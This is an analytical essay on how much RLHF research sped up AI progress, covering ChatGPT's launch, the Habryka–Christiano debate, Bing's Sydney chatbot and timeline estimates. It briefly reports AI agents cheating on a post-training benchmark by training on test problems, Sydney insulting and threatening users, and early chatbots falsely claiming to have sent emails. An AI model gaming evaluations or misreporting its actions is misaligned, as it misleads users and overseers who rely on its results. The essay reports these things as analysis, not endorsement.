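Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes the benchmark's results, describes the overall score as a measure of broad skill in post-training. But the models the agents produce are narrow, because an agent trains for one test at a time, while a company's version has to handle all of them. Some agents also cheated. Opus 4.6 broke the contamination rules in 12 of 84 runs, mostly by training on test problems, and those runs counted as no improvement.

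Agents have since improved. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives scores for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, which started at 4.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score to 36.5%, closing about 79% of the gap to the official version's 44.8%. Its version beat the official one at function calling but scored only 14% in creative writing, compared with 49%. These figures are not directly comparable with the averages over four models, or with the figures in *RSI-Prime* (2026), which come from a later version of the benchmark with six tests and different weights.

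The agents' success also seems dependable. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyses 1,338 runs, in which agents carried out the whole process and improved on the base model on every test. In one run, Claude Code raised a model's score on school mathematics from 10% to 65% in four hours, using four rounds of supervised fine-tuning. Basic post-training is now cheap and routine enough for agents to do.

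### Preference tuning and dangerous abilities

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the backflip experiment, claimed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF does not appear to raise the capabilities most relevant to risk. Long tasks that a model carries out alone are a reasonable test of this claim, because an AI system that caused serious harm by itself would need to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes. METR's tasks are only a rough proxy, though, because METR did not design them specifically to measure dangerous abilities.

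If "RLHF" means post-training as a whole, as it often did in 2023, the evidence is against Christiano. OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate on METR's tasks sixfold. In tests by Qin and colleagues, tuned models also finished many more software tasks than their base versions, even though the agent program was built to help the base versions.

The claim is better supported for preference tuning alone. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to make Yu and colleagues' models capable software agents and to teach function calling in PostTrainBench. METR used a reward model trained on human ratings of an agent's actions, but this was one of several changes that together brought no clear improvement. Anthropic isolated preference training in a coding experiment and found only modest gains.

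This evidence has a serious gap, because most of it shows that developers in 2026 can do without preference tuning, not that it added little to the models of 2023. Those models learned from far fewer examples of agents at work. An agent has to understand what its user wants and keep to it, and preference tuning accounted for more than half of InstructGPT's improvement in raters' judgments. Some of GPT-4's 26 points could well have come from RLHF. To find out how many, OpenAI would have to run METR's tasks on copies of GPT-4 from immediately before and after RLHF.

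The value of post-training may also differ between threats. It mainly saves time for an attacker who can retry freely. The self-correction that Qin and colleagues saw in tuned models would matter much more for an AI system acting alone, which might get only one chance.

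## Did RLHF cause ChatGPT's success and the race that followed?

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on 30 November 2022. According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), some estimates gave it 100 million users by January, which would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever. Google and Microsoft released their own chatbots within months.

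Critics of RLHF use ChatGPT as their main example of safety research contributing to an AI race. On their account, RLHF made the model behave well, which made it popular, and its popularity attracted money and rivals. If they are right, the modest effect of preference tuning on test scores matters much less, because companies couldn't have sold the model without RLHF.

### The dispute between Habryka and Christiano

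In early 2023, Paul Christiano published an essay defending his work on RLHF at OpenAI, arguing that RLHF did not yet matter much to AI companies' income. Oliver Habryka, who heads a non-profit that supports AI safety researchers, was baffled to read this just after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it deserved most of the credit for that success.

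Habryka said he had argued for two years that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. He recalled that Christiano had doubted this, reasoning that companies focused on capabilities would already have been working on RLHF if it were so valuable.

Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, whereas its earlier models were meant for software developers, and anyone could easily try it. Most people also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so ChatGPT came as a shock. Christiano thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, partly because he saw only a modest difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

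Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about what had held back earlier chatbots. Habryka thought the biggest problem was stopping them from saying controversial things, which he expected to be much harder with supervised training. Christiano thought the underlying models had been too weak.

Christiano conceded that releasing ChatGPT might have been a very destructive decision. But that criticism applies to the product launch, and OpenAI could have kept using RLHF without putting a free chatbot on the web.

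Other people in the discussion were also divided. One thought that a chatbot made with imitation and clever prompts would have impressed journalists and investors just as much. Another had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive, but noticed the day it came out that ChatGPT was much better. This comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the new training method, the conversational format and the free website reached the public at almost the same time. OpenAI had released text-davinci-003, which it trained with reinforcement learning, only a few days before ChatGPT.

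### How OpenAI built ChatGPT

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley. Schulman described the work in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*.

His account contradicts Habryka's claim that RLHF was nearly the only change since GPT-3. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer model that finished training in early 2022 and was good at language and code. The team originally gave the chatbot a web browser, but later focused less on browsing because the model already knew so much.

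Schulman also thought that the chat format improved the training. OpenAI's earlier instruction-following models had the vague task of completing a text helpfully, which confused both the models and the people labelling their answers. People had a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should behave in a conversation. With chat data, the model developed a more consistent personality and became better at recognising its own limits. The chat format, which Christiano emphasised, therefore also made human feedback more effective, so its contribution is hard to separate from RLHF's.

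Some improvements took very little data. Early versions of the chatbot would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. About 30 examples explaining that the model couldn't do such things largely fixed the problem, even for abilities the examples didn't mention.

Patel asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close", but not with a single round of training on human-written answers, because it is hard to fit a model to such data perfectly. Without reinforcement learning, he would have wanted several rounds in which people edited the model's answers and trained it on the edited versions, which he thought would have taken real work.

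This partly supports Christiano, since it means OpenAI could have managed without reinforcement learning. But as Schulman pointed out, his alternative looks more like reinforcement learning than ordinary imitation does, because people keep responding to what the model itself writes. A critic could reasonably say that it borrows RLHF's most important idea and leaves out only the algorithm.

Schulman also said that adding a chat window to the RL-trained instruction model released shortly before ChatGPT would have produced something fairly close to ChatGPT. That model was good at writing and poetry but less accurate about facts and its own limits. So RLHF without the conversational training might also have been nearly enough.

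Few people are better placed to judge than Schulman. As lead author of the PPO paper, he had no obvious reason to play down reinforcement learning. But he was guessing about products nobody had built.

### Bing as a test of life without RLHF

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, using an OpenAI model that Microsoft described as more powerful than ChatGPT. Users soon published conversations in which the chatbot, code-named Sydney, insulted or threatened them. The post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* collected examples and expressed surprise at how bad the fine-tuning seemed. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations, at one point to five exchanges.

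Habryka saw this as a test of his claim. He believed Microsoft had trained the chatbot with the next best method after RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable".

He based his belief about the training on a guess by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen argued that the two months between ChatGPT's success and Bing's launch were too short for Microsoft to build its own RLHF system, and that OpenAI was unlikely to have shared one. A Microsoft manager had also described the company's safety work at length, mentioning fine-tuning and filters but not reinforcement learning. The chatbot also often repeated itself, which human raters would probably have penalised.

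Supervised training could also explain the hostility. A model that has only learned to imitate tends to continue a conversation in the same tone, so once an argument starts, it tends to keep arguing. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, similarly said that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what and continued the pattern.

Later reports supported part of Branwen's guess. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing used GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing out an unreleased version of GPT-4 without more training, because reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time. Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, thought events had proved the warnings right. But "more training" could mean RLHF, further supervised training or both.

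One participant in the discussion objected that Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly. Text-davinci-002 and an early-2022 version of Google's LaMDA were trained without RLHF, yet neither repeated itself in this way. If the objection is right, Bing's behavior resulted from hurried training and is little evidence of how well careful supervised training could work.

Habryka was sceptical and offered a bet. He expected the chatbot's failures to remain much worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to fix them with supervised training alone, and he predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF. On 1 March, Parakhin wrote that Bing's new modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". This fits Habryka's prediction but doesn't settle the bet. Microsoft never tried supervised training alone, and it may have chosen RLHF because RLHF was available and convenient.

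Bing's behavior may have had other causes. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, suggested in Communications of the ACM that Microsoft might have tried to reuse an existing RLHF system with a newer language model and found that it didn't work. In that case, Bing would be an example of RLHF failing. Bing also searched the web, which let users influence its replies by publishing pages for it to find. ChatGPT had no web search at launch, so it avoided that problem.

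Schulman's interview gives another reason to treat Bing as only weak evidence that a powerful model has to be tuned with RLHF, though Bing is good evidence that such a model needs careful tuning. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI first tuned it with the methods it used for its instruction-following models, then the company's main reinforcement learning project. The results were sometimes amazing, but the model often made things up and occasionally gave "unhinged" replies. If that tuning included reinforcement learning, as Schulman's description suggests, then an early GPT-4 could behave strangely even with RLHF.

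### Rare failures matter more than averages

Habryka's better argument is that supervised training and RLHF might produce similar answers most of the time but differ in how often they produce terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about the terrible answers. This argument doesn't depend on how Microsoft trained its chatbot. Branwen added that accuracy on ordinary test questions is a poor predictor of how a model will behave when thousands of people try to make it misbehave.

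Suppose one chatbot gives an offensive reply in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and another in 1 of every 100,000. The two may well get the same score on a test of 500 ordinary prompts, because the first has a 61% chance of giving no offensive reply. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023. If each visitor had one conversation, the first chatbot would offend 13,000 people a day and the second 130.

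Testing for such rare failures takes a lot of data. If a chatbot fails with probability $q$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ conversations is $(1-q)^n$. For this to fall below 5%, $n$ has to be about $3/q$. A developer would therefore need about 3,000 conversations without a failure to be reasonably confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 for 1 in 100,000. The result would apply only to users like those in the test.

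At Microsoft, for example, Parakhin said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without a single complaint of this kind, and that most conversations had only one to three exchanges. However, Fortune (2023) found a message on Microsoft's own support forum, dated 23 November 2022, from a user in India whom the chatbot had reportedly called "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those other users received after the launch.

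URIAL and LIMA give this argument some support, since a prompt or a small training set made base models helpful but was less reliable at preventing unsafe replies. Neither tested Schulman's alternative, in which people correct a model's own answers over several rounds. That method might close much of the gap, because it would also give developers repeated chances to find and fix bad replies.

Microsoft launched its chatbot and kept it available despite its bad replies. It limited conversations and then, as Roach reports, slowly relaxed the limits as the model improved. With fewer bad replies, Microsoft could have offered a better product sooner. A company more worried about its reputation might not have released a chatbot at all unless it gave fewer bad replies.

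### How Google and Microsoft reacted

Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. In December 2022, Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red' amid the rising popularity* (2022) relayed a New York Times report that the company had declared an internal emergency and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved some teams to work on AI products. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) reported that Google was concerned people might use chatbots instead of its search engine, and noted that Google's executives had been publicly cautious about adding new AI features.

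Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. It had built two chatbots, Meena and LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out. Schulman remembered them as good at conversation but designed more for fun, such as playing a character, than for practical work. ChatGPT therefore seems to have affected Google's urgency to release a chatbot more than its ability to build one.

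Microsoft's behaviour is harder to attribute to ChatGPT, because much of it had begun earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2019 | Microsoft and OpenAI begin their current partnership |
| Late 2020 | Microsoft begins testing Sydney in India |
| Summer 2022 | OpenAI shares its next-generation model with Microsoft |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google declares its "code red" |
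| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion |
| February 2023 | Google announces Bard; Microsoft launches the new Bing |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; Google opens Bard to the public |

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a date for the company's partnership with OpenAI in Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* calls the model that OpenAI shared in summer 2022 "game-changing". The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was still adding OpenAI's technology to Bing when OpenAI gave it a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and that some employees feared ChatGPT would overshadow Bing.

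Microsoft was planning a chatbot for Bing before anyone outside OpenAI's circle had used ChatGPT. The public excitement about ChatGPT probably made the project more urgent and prominent. It may also have affected how much Microsoft invested in OpenAI, but Microsoft had other reasons to invest, since the two companies were longtime partners and Microsoft had already seen OpenAI's next model.

The rivalry was still going in December 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that his memo promised a model that beat Google's Gemini 3 in internal tests. By then, companies were competing with newer models and training methods, so ChatGPT's original tuning could explain only how the contest had started.

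### How much credit RLHF deserves

Habryka and Christiano disagree partly because they divide up the credit differently. Suppose ChatGPT needed a strong base model, tuning that made it usable, a conversational format and free access. If removing any one of these would have prevented its success, each could be given 100% of the credit, for a total of 400%. Christiano raised a similar objection to Habryka's estimate of ChatGPT's effect on investment. He argued that if Habryka treated every important decision at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft the same way, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment.

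It is more useful to compare ChatGPT with the product OpenAI could have made without RLHF. For illustration, suppose ChatGPT had a 90% chance of taking off, a version with Schulman's repeated supervised training had a 70% chance, and an untuned model on the same website had a 5% chance. RLHF would then have raised the chance by 85 percentage points over the untuned model, but by only 20 over supervised training. Habryka would be right that tuning removed a commercial bottleneck, and Christiano would also be right that another method could have removed most of it.

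The real numbers are unknown. Schulman's account suggests the second gap was fairly small, though the argument about rare failures suggests it could have been larger than ordinary tests show. RLHF probably made ChatGPT better and more reliable, but most of ChatGPT's success depended on a strong base model, some form of careful tuning, and a free, conversational product. Human feedback in the broader sense, including people correcting a model's own answers, deserves considerably more credit than the reinforcement learning step alone.

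RLHF contributed less to the race than to ChatGPT's success. Google's emergency was a direct reaction to ChatGPT's popularity, so RLHF contributed to it as far as it made ChatGPT popular. ChatGPT had less influence on Microsoft's plans, but those plans depended on OpenAI's models and may have benefited from OpenAI's earlier work on RLHF.

Christiano also thought that people would soon have discovered how good language models had become, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which came out only three and a half months after ChatGPT. But OpenAI used RLHF for GPT-4 too. If GPT-4 would have alarmed Google just as much, then the race didn't depend on ChatGPT, but it may still have depended on RLHF. Without RLHF, OpenAI would have needed another way to make GPT-4 fit for the public, and the problems with its first tuned versions suggest that this would have taken considerable work.

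## How much sooner does powerful AI arrive because of RLHF research?

In their exchange about ChatGPT, Habryka guessed that it had brought powerful AI 8 to 16 weeks closer, and Christiano guessed 1 to 4 weeks. Neither built a detailed model, but they gave enough of their reasoning to show why their answers differ.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, mainly by increasing competition between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, that it varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, was due to new products. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

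Christiano had called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but he accepted it once he saw how broadly Habryka defined AI investment. It is an increase of 2–5% on a total of $200–500 billion. Christiano also found a flaw in his own objection that effects of this size would add up to more than the total variation. For independent effects, the squares add up to the square of the total, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each account for $10 billion, because $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$.

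Christiano guessed that a lasting increase of 2–5% would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) forward by one to two weeks. An increase for a single year would bring it forward by less than a week. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If spending grows at a continuous rate $g$ per year, raising it permanently by a fraction $x$ moves the whole spending curve forward by

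$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1+x)}{g}$$

years. If spending doubles every year, $g$ is about 0.69, and an increase of 2–5% moves the curve forward by 1.5 to 3.7 weeks. Progress also depends on time and skilled people, which money can't fully replace, so AGI would come forward by less.

Habryka's estimate is higher mainly because he guessed that the money ChatGPT brought into AI would shorten timelines three to five times as much per dollar as other AI spending, since he expected a good part of it to go to companies aiming directly at AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. For example, a 5% chance of bringing AGI forward by two years would add about five weeks to the average.

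The multiplier depends on how much AI spending already goes to AGI research. Habryka had earlier guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications shortens timelines a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If AGI research makes up a fraction $a$ of all AI spending, the average AI dollar shortens timelines $a + 0.1(1-a)$ times as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. Even if all of ChatGPT's money went to AGI research, a multiplier of 5 would require $a$ to be about 11%, and a multiplier of 3 about 26%. Neither man had data on this fraction.

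All these figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. If ChatGPT had a 90% chance of becoming popular with RLHF and would have had a 70% chance with careful supervised training instead, RLHF would account for 22% of the expected effect. That would be about 2 to 4 weeks on Habryka's figures and less than 1 week on Christiano's.

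Christiano also made what he called a wild guess about the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought it had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. The guess covers only his own contribution, not all RLHF research.

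### What would have happened without the safety researchers

If someone else would have developed RLHF later, safety researchers are responsible only for the time in between. Suppose an invention makes AI progress $1+s$ times as fast, and a research team makes it available $m$ weeks earlier than anyone else would have. In those $m$ weeks, the field makes extra progress that would have taken $sm$ weeks at the old pace, or $sm/(1+s)$ weeks at the new one. Every later milestone therefore arrives earlier by

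$$\Delta t = \frac{s}{1+s}\,m.$$

Christiano thought that GPT-4 would have gotten the attention of investors and rivals if ChatGPT hadn't, and OpenAI released GPT-4 only 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If the excitement made progress during those weeks 10% faster, ChatGPT's earlier release saved 1.4 weeks, and if it made progress 30% faster, the release saved 3.5 weeks. Even the low end of Habryka's range would require the speed of progress to have more than doubled. His estimate therefore makes sense only if GPT-4 would have had much less effect without ChatGPT, or if ChatGPT changed the AI race in ways that GPT-4 would not have.

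The wait for RLHF itself might have been much longer than 15 weeks. If RLHF made progress 10% faster, each year it came early brought AGI almost five weeks closer. But if it only made products better, without speeding up research or attracting money, then once others had it too, its early arrival would have no lasting effect on when AGI arrives.

The two men disagreed about how long the wait would have been. Habryka claimed that among labs focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. But he overlooked DeepMind, which used RLHF in 2022 to train two language models, GopherCite and Sparrow.

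Christiano replied that Schulman's team would have done the work anyway. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and Christiano thought he would have turned to language models after GPT-3's success even if nobody had already tried RLHF on them. Habryka thought Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

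Habryka wanted evidence from a company without such close ties to Christiano's colleagues, but DeepMind has those ties too. Geoffrey Irving, who started the OpenAI team that first applied RLHF to language models, later moved there. DeepMind's GopherCite and Sparrow therefore don't show that a company would have developed RLHF independently.

OpenAI's safety researchers started early. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015, and a 2017 prototype using an older type of language model did not look promising enough to continue. Irving's team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano thinks other people would have done the work later, once it mattered commercially. This is plausible, because a company with a capable model that is hard to control has a strong reason to look for a fix. But we can't infer from this whether finding one would have taken three months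 or two years.

### Doing something sooner still matters

One critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano disagreed, because he thinks most science and engineering matters mainly by making things happen sooner, and that doing them differently can matter too.

Someone who excuses the harm of RLHF research by saying that RLHF was inevitable can credit the research only with the benefit of having RLHF early. Habryka complained that some supporters of the research had told him it probably would not have happened without them. If they were right, they could not also dismiss its effect on timelines as inevitable.

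In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture raised the related worry that if every safety researcher excuses a small acceleration because others would soon have caused it, the accelerations can add up. A hundred people who each bring AGI forward by four days would together bring it forward by more than a year if their contributions don't overlap. Overlap can also hide a group's effect, because if two teams would each have invented RLHF without the other, stopping only one would change nothing, but stopping both might delay RLHF by years. Christiano's estimate of a few days could therefore be right for him but much too low for the whole field.

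Conjecture also argued that a small advance early on can have large consequences because progress compounds. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind, replied that the "small" advance in Conjecture's graph equaled a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. He thought an advance that large would require something like getting GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing power.

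Shah's argument holds mathematically if progress is exponential. Suppose capability is $C(t) = C_0e^{kt}$ and a discovery multiplies it by $1+\varepsilon$. Every later milestone then arrives $\ln(1+\varepsilon)/k$ earlier, whenever the discovery happens. If capability doubles every year, a 5% improvement brings AGI forward by 3.7 weeks, whether it comes one year before AGI or ten. The absolute gap between capability with and without the discovery keeps growing, which makes the graph look alarming, but the gap in time stays the same.

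Compounding matters more if AI speeds up its own development enough to make growth faster than exponential. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* suggested hyperbolic growth as a case where Conjecture might be right. In the simplest version, $dC/dt = kC^2$, the time left before capability becomes infinite is $1/(kC)$. A 5% improvement then divides the remaining time by 1.05, which saves about 25 weeks if it comes ten years before that point but only about five weeks if it comes two years before. No real curve goes to infinity, and nobody knows which kind of curve describes AI progress over such a period.

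### The overhang argument

Christiano also doubts that withholding RLHF would have gained much useful time. He argues that it would have led to a capability overhang, a gap between what AI systems can do and what people realise or make use of. In his view, people would have underestimated language models for longer and invested less, then hurried to catch up once they noticed. He would rather see transformative AI come from $10 billion training runs than from $1 billion ones, because companies that start from lower spending can scale up faster.

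In the discussion of Conjecture's post, he put rough numbers on this. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because building chips and training researchers take time that excitement can't remove. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. If $v_{\text{now}}$ and $v_{\text{later}}$ are the values of a year now and a year close to dangerous AI, the net effect is

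$$-v_{\text{now}} + 0.5\,v_{\text{later}},$$

which is zero when later years are worth twice as much. Christiano thinks later years are worth considerably more than earlier ones, because researchers will have systems in front of them that show the dangerous behaviour they want to study.

He thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, before ChatGPT. In his view, the overhang reduces that harm but doesn't remove it, so he did not conclude that ChatGPT was good for safety. His estimate of one to four weeks is for the overall effect on timelines, so halving it to allow for the overhang would count the overhang twice.

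Conjecture objected that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Its example was prompting a model to write out a chain of thought. Conjecture thought that only a small group of hobbyists had used the technique for a few years, and that this had greatly slowed progress. A commenter replied that researchers inside AI companies had also thought of it, and that it caught on once models were good enough to benefit. If so, keeping the technique quiet hardly delayed progress.

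Another participant in the discussion said that closing an overhang early is clearly good if someone is almost certain to close it eventually and closing it early doesn't lead to more investment or new ideas. ChatGPT fails the second condition, since much of the case against it is that it attracted investment.

Some evidence also goes against Christiano's idea that a burst of progress now means slower progress later. A commenter from AI Impacts, a group that studies technological change, described unpublished work on AI and other technologies, which they warned was preliminary. It found that a large advance had no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If AI follows this pattern, a year gained now would make powerful AI arrive close to a full year sooner. But results from other technologies may not apply to a field where spending can grow so quickly.

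### More competitors

More competitors could make AI more dangerous even if it arrived on the same date. Habryka worried that AI would be much harder to regulate with Microsoft and Google both racing, and he thought these companies were less careful than the leading AI laboratories of the time. Christiano suspected that the number of people entering the field mattered more than the weeks by which AI would arrive sooner.

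The size of this harm depends on how long the world could otherwise have delayed powerful AI. In a December 2022 discussion published by Conjecture, Christiano predicted that concern about AI would delay it by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle. In the median scenario among those that go badly, he expected one to two years. If extra competition reduced that longer delay by 10%, the loss would be 5 to 10 weeks, more than his whole estimate for ChatGPT. Those weeks would also be lost shortly before powerful AI arrives, when he thinks time is most valuable.

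Competition could also have the opposite effect. As one commenter pointed out, large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Sudden advances that disrupt people's work may make the public more willing to support regulation. Simply converting the number of competitors into weeks and adding them to the other estimate would ignore these effects.

### The guesses of 2023 in hindsight

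Microsoft's January 2023 investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion, was as large as Habryka's entire estimate, but it doesn't confirm the estimate, because Microsoft had reasons to invest that didn't depend on ChatGPT.

Spending on AI has since grown well beyond its 2023 level, which could support either Christiano or Habryka. A single extra $10 billion matters less as the total rises. If annual spending is now four times what Habryka assumed, $10 billion is only 0.5–1.25% of it. But ChatGPT may have raised the growth rate of spending, in which case its effect gets larger each year. If spending would have grown by 40% a year without ChatGPT but grew by 50% with it, annual spending would be 23% higher after three years, far above the 2–5% that Christiano used. Actual spending can't settle the disagreement because nobody knows how much companies would have spent without ChatGPT.

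Christiano gave his estimate of a few days in a footnote that he added long after publishing his essay. He still thought RLHF was valuable, but believed people overestimated how differently it made models behave compared with other training methods. Bringing forward a ChatGPT-style awakening to AI by a week did not seem to him a major harm, and he thought it might even have been good. Christiano is unusually well informed about the subject, but he is judging his own work.

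### Do reasoning models descend from RLHF?

The estimates from 2023 leave out any contribution of RLHF research to reasoning models, which may be its largest effect. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If RLHF research made these models possible earlier, it could have brought powerful AI forward by far more than ChatGPT's publicity did.

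Reinforcement learning has become a very large part of AI development. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. Pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%, though the figures for later quarters are projections. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, as saying that more than half of its training work involved reinforcement learning in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI sells these services, and its customers may not be typical.

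These figures show how much reinforcement learning matters now, but not where it came from. In the open research that Lambert describes, its current use grew quite directly out of RLHF. He presents his own projects as a bridge from copying RLHF to the foundations of reasoning. They include Zephyr β and Tülu 2, two preference-tuned models from late 2023, and Tülu 3, which added RLVR a year later.

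There is less evidence for OpenAI. Christiano recalls that Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure to train language models with human feedback, and later teams may have benefited from that code and experience. OpenAI has published too little about how it made o1 to show whether they did.

Human feedback contributed less to the algorithms. Reinforcement learning on scores computed by a program is older than RLHF, and RLVR is a return to it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason without any preference data. By 2025, at least, training a model to reason did not require human preferences, though DeepSeek could still draw on what other companies had learned from RLHF about training language models.

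RLHF may matter more again as developers move beyond mathematics and code. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning now relies heavily on language models to grade work that no program can check. Such a learned judge is more like RLHF's reward model than like a program that checks answers. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* had earlier expected more reinforcement learning on complicated tasks from start to finish, and more "RLHF-style optimization".

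The formula for an earlier invention shows how much the answer could matter. The table gives the number of weeks by which AGI would come forward if RLHF research had brought reasoning models forward and those models permanently increased the pace of progress:

| Reasoning models arrived earlier by | Progress 20% faster | Progress 50% faster | Progress 100% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
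| 6 months | 4.3 | 8.7 | 13 |
| 12 months | 8.7 | 17 | 26 |

The effect is about the size of Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT if the head start is a month, and could be larger than Habryka's estimate if it is a year.

RLHF research is unlikely to have brought RLVR forward by several years, because RLVR needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Earlier base models rarely solved hard mathematics problems, so RLVR would have achieved much less with them. Once base models were good enough, companies had a strong reason to try a kind of training that had long worked in games. RLHF probably helped them do it faster by giving them working code and experienced staff. This could plausibly have saved a few months, which would make the indirect effect at least as important as anything Habryka and Christiano counted in 2023.

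## Should safety researchers avoid work that also adds capability?

Even if RLHF research brought powerful AI only a few weeks closer, that would be a drawback, and a safety researcher choosing a project has to decide what would justify it. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers measure a method's effects on both safety and general capability, and prefer methods that improve what they call the safety-capabilities ratio. More cautious researchers would choose work that improves safety and leaves general capability roughly unchanged.

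Nobody has to do any literal division. Safety scores often rise by themselves as models become more capable, so the aim is to improve safety by more than that. Suppose a safety score usually rises by $b$ points for each extra point of capability. If a method adds $\Delta s$ points of safety and $\Delta c$ points of capability, its own contribution to safety is roughly

$$\Delta s - b\,\Delta c.$$

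With $b = 0.5$, a method that adds 6 points of safety and 4 of capability contributes 4 points of safety beyond those expected from the capability gain. A method that adds 6 points of safety and 12 of capability contributes none, because any equally capable model would probably have scored just as well on safety.

The result depends heavily on what counts as capability. InstructGPT improved greatly on TruthfulQA but not on reading comprehension or translation, so RLHF does very well under the rule when judged by those tests. But critics of RLHF mainly object to how useful it made the model, and RLHF does much worse under the rule if helpfulness counts as a capability.

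### Two answers to a questionnaire

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their advice into a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, which researchers can attach to a paper. In it, researchers explain how their work improves safety more than capability and describe a way it could hasten the dangers of AI.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) filled in a questionnaire about existential risk for *The Expertise Problem*, their study of human feedback from people with different specialities. In simulated control tasks, they found that RLHF worked much better when each comparison went to the simulated teacher who knew most about it. They acknowledged that better reward models could hasten existential risk, since reward models had already improved language models a great deal. Easier training might also let more people use advanced AI for harmful purposes. They still expected to do more good than harm. Companies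 can easily train AI to maximise clicks, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman hoped better feedback would help AI improve as quickly at tasks that are harder to measure, including alignment research. They said they were uncertain about this and referred readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing view.

*SuperHF*, which proposes a simpler alternative to RLHF, gave a more confident answer. It reported a significant improvement in safety and no significant change in capability, but its results support the claim about capability better than the claim about safety. The SuperHF model scored 34.5% on MMLU, compared with 34.4% for Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, and both scored 62.9% on tests of common sense. On one version of TruthfulQA, SuperHF scored 26.1% and Alpaca 24.8%, a difference within the margin of error, and SuperHF did no better on a test of harmlessness.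 It did do better on a test of judgements about virtue, and it was better calibrated.

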